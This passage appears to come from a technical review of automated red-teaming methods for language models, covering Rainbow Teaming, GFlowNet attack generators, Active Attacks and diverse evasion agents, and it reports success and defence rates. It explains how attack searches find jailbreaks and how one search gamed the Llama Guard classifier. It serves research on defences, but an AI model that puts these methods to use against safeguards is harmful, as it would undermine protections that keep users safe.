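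Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), mostly at Meta, brought this method to language models in *Rainbow Teaming*. Their grid has ten categories of harm along one side and ten styles of attack, such as role play, along the other, for a total of 100 cells. Each step works as follows:

- The system picks a stored attack at random and a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current attacks work poorly.
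- A language model rewrites the attack to fit the new category of harm, then the new style.
- The system discards the rewrite if its wording is too close to the original's.
- The target replies, and a judge decides whether this reply is more harmful than the reply to the cell's current attack. The winner keeps the cell.

After 2,000 steps, about 92 per cent of the attacks in the grid succeeded against Llama 2 and Llama 3 chatbots, and 98 per cent against two less robust models. Each stored attack is the best of about twenty attempts on average, so these figures are closer to the share of cells in which the search found a weakness, and are not comparable with the success rate of a trained generator.

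More attacks succeeded when the team reused old attacks from other cells than when it wrote every attack from scratch or rewrote attacks only within their own cell. In a separate test, which looked for trivia questions that the target answers wrongly, the full method filled 97 per cent of the grid, while writing each question from scratch filled 90 per cent.

The cells take over the role of the novelty weight, and their labels can be misleading. The system assigns the cell before writing the attack and doesn't check afterwards that the attack belongs there. Samvelyan and colleagues argue that a classifier would make mistakes and that assigning cells in advance keeps the language model from neglecting some of them. But one attack with minor changes can then fill many cells, as their test without the wording filter shows:

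| Wording filter | ASR | Word overlap among attacks |
|---|---|---|
| On | 92% | 0.42 |
| Off | 99% | 0.79 |

Without the filter, the grid was just as full and the success rate was higher, but the attacks were much more alike. Even with the filter, two rewrites of the same attack can resemble each other, because the filter compares each rewrite only with its parent.

Choosing the cells in advance has other drawbacks. A strategy missing from the list has no cell of its own, so the search can keep it only by filing it under the wrong label. Finer categories also leave fewer attempts for each cell. A third feature with ten values would create 1,000 cells and reduce the attempts for each from twenty to two. *RainbowPlus* (2025) criticises the limit of one attack per cell, which discards every other success of the same kind, and the computation needed to compare replies in pairs.

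Pairwise comparison still has an advantage over classifier scores. When the team instead kept whichever attack scored higher on the safety classifier Llama Guard, success rose according to Llama Guard but fell according to GPT-4. The search had begun to exploit the classifier, and it almost stopped replacing attacks once scores reached the maximum of 1.

The choice of judge also affects the measured success rate when goals are specific. The team used the method to generate ten attacks for each of 100 named harmful behaviours. At least one attack succeeded for 41 of the behaviours when judged by Llama Guard, but for only 7 when judged by the benchmark's own classifier.

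The grids were useful for training the target. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on 1,200 of the attacks, with refusals as the correct replies, cut the success rate of 300 others from 92 to 0.3 per cent. But rerunning the whole search on the fine-tuned model still produced successful attacks for 39 per cent of the grid, so testing on unused attacks from the same source had greatly overstated the improvement.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

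A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is meant to build variety into the generator's policy instead of storing it in a separate grid. It should produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. If the only three possible attacks had rewards of 6, 3 and 1, a generator that maximised reward would always write the first, while a GFlowNet should write them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time.

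Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) applied this method to chatbots in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*. For each attack x, training reduces the loss

[log(Z × π(x) / R(x))]²

where π(x) is the probability of the attack, R(x) is its reward and Z is a number learned along the way. The loss is zero for every attack only when π(x) = R(x) / Z. In the three-attack example, Z should be 10. If the generator wrote the first attack 90 per cent of the time and the third 1 per cent, their losses would be 0.16 and 5.3. The first attack is somewhat too common and the third is far too rare, so training pushes harder on the third whenever it comes up.

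The generator can keep learning from a store of earlier attacks, because the attacks it trains on don't have to come from the current policy. This may be a bigger difference from ordinary training than the target distribution is, since the ideal policy under a KL penalty has a form similar to that target.

The reward has two parts:

R(x) = exp(average log toxicity / β) × π_ref(x)^(1/γ)

Toxicity is a classifier's probability that the target's reply is harmful, and π_ref is the starting model. The designer sets two "temperatures", β and γ, instead of weights. As with a low KL weight, a low β turns small differences in toxicity into large differences in probability. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write two attacks, and the replies to one always score 0.9 and the replies to the other 0.8. The first should then appear (0.9 / 0.8)^(1/β) times as often:

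| β | How many times as often |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 130,000 |

Lee and colleagues tried β at 1 and at ten values from 0.01 to 0.1. When β is 0.01, sampling in proportion to reward is almost the same as maximising it. Depending on β, the generator either lost much of its variety or succeeded much less often.

The second factor of the reward can cause the same concentration, because a long text is usually less probable than a short one. In one of the paper's examples, two attacks received nearly equal toxicity scores, but the logarithm of the second factor was about −83 for the 17-word attack and −26 for the 10-word one. Sampling in proportion to that reward would practically never produce the longer attack.

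To solve this, the team added a second stage. They stored every attack from training that passed one threshold for toxicity and another for likelihood, then retrained the original model to imitate the stored attacks, giving each equal weight. Retraining took about two hours, after 42 hours of GFlowNet training, and made the result much less sensitive to β. At this stage, the thresholds matter more than the temperatures. Because each attack has equal weight, a strategy that supplies 90 per cent of the stored attacks will still dominate.

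The next table shows success rates for generators trained against the small chatbot Gemma-2b, first on that chatbot and then on ten others.

| Training | Gemma-2b | Ten other chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Success with a KL penalty | 98% | 0% on nine, 91% on one |
| Hong and colleagues' reward | 0% | 0% on all |
| GFlowNet only | 12% | 4–44% |
| GFlowNet, then imitation | 85% | 23–77% |

The first generator wrote almost the same attack every time, so its 98 per cent success rate came from exploiting one weakness, which only one of the other chatbots shared. The GFlowNet alone did worse on Gemma-2b than an untrained model given five examples of attacks (18 per cent). Most of the final success rate therefore depends on the imitation stage, and the GFlowNet contributed by finding attacks worth imitating. Against Llama 2, it collected 9,021 of them, while Lee and colleagues found none with Hong and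 colleagues' reward.

### Changing the target so that old attacks stop working

In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) train the target to refuse the attacks already found, which makes repeats less rewarding without a novelty term.

The procedure runs in rounds. A GFlowNet generator attacks the target, and the system stores every attack whose toxicity score passes a threshold. It then fine-tunes the target on refusals to the stored attacks, resets the generator to its starting model and clears its memory of past rewards. After five rounds, a final generator learns to imitate the attacks from all of them. The designer decides how often to update the target and how thoroughly to train it, instead of setting a novelty weight.

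To compare methods, the team fine-tuned fresh copies of four small chatbots on 1,024 attacks from each source, then tested every copy against attacks from all the methods. The defence rate is the share of attacks that failed.

| Source of training attacks | Average defence rate |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 39.6% |
| Generator rewarded for success | 81.5% |
| Success and novelty rewards | 82.9% |
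| GFlowNet | 91.0% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99.7% |

The paper's abstract describes an improvement in success rate from 0.07 to 31.28 per cent, but the two figures come from tests against different targets. The new attacks succeeded 31.28 per cent of the time against a target trained on plain GFlowNet attacks, while plain GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07 per cent of the time against a target trained on the new ones. This suggests that the new attacks cover nearly everything in the old set and a good deal more.

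The attacks were also spread over more categories of harm. Embedding distance can be high within a single category, as in the ROSE comparison, so Yun and colleagues measured average categorical distance, which is the share of attack pairs in different categories. Diversity rose over the first five rounds and then levelled off. Updating the target added only 78 minutes to 22.5 hours of training.

The attacks found on a model with 1.5 billion parameters also helped protect larger ones. Nine other chatbots, with up to 70 billion parameters, had defence rates of 97 to 99 per cent after training on these attacks.

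However, these rates come from fixed sets of attacks, and the second run of Rainbow Teaming suggests that a new search against the hardened targets would find more weaknesses. The team also checked that the target kept its scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, but those tests don't measure whether it had started to refuse harmless questions.

In Tava's experiments, lightly updating the target delayed the narrowing of attacks but didn't prevent it. Active Attacks trains the target on everything found so far and also resets the generator, which removes any learned bias toward particular attacks. The main comparison changes both at once, so it doesn't show whether the reset or the stronger training matters more. Attacks from later rounds succeeded against a modified target, so testers interested in the original have to retest those attacks on it.

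### Several generators trained to differ

Variety can also come from training several generators and rewarding each for differing from the others. Rivas and Piplai do this in *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026). The target is a classifier that labels network traffic as harmless or malicious, and each generator makes limited changes to the 1,825 numbers that describe a piece of malicious traffic. Besides a reward for evasion, with a penalty for large changes, generator n receives

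cos(its past changes, its current change) − average of cos(its past changes, another generator's past changes)

where cos is the cosine similarity. If all the generators make the same change every time, the two parts cancel and the reward is 0. If each repeats its own change and those changes are at right angles, it is 1.

The first part therefore rewards each generator for repeating itself. Collapse within a generator is by design, and the number of generators sets how many strategies the tester can expect. The evasion and difference rewards are still added together, each with an implicit weight of 1.

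In the main experiment, four generators attacked in turn, and the defender retrained the classifier after each attack. Accuracy recovered to between 88 and 98 per cent each time, then usually fell further under the next attack. Rivas and Piplai attribute this to the variety of the strategies. But in another experiment, one generator attacked three times in a row before the next took over, and accuracy fell just as far:

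| Attack | Accuracy, different generator each time | Accuracy, same generator each time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 89% | 89% |
| Second | 35% | 32% |
| Third | 7% | 5% |

A generator can learn a new change in each round, so the right-hand column may not show exactly the same strategy repeated. Still, switching generators made no visible difference over the first three attacks. A plot shows that most generators made changes in different directions, so the difference reward may have produced variety even if variety didn't cause the damage. Rivas and Piplai report no run without that reward, which would help show whether it affected variety, damage or both.
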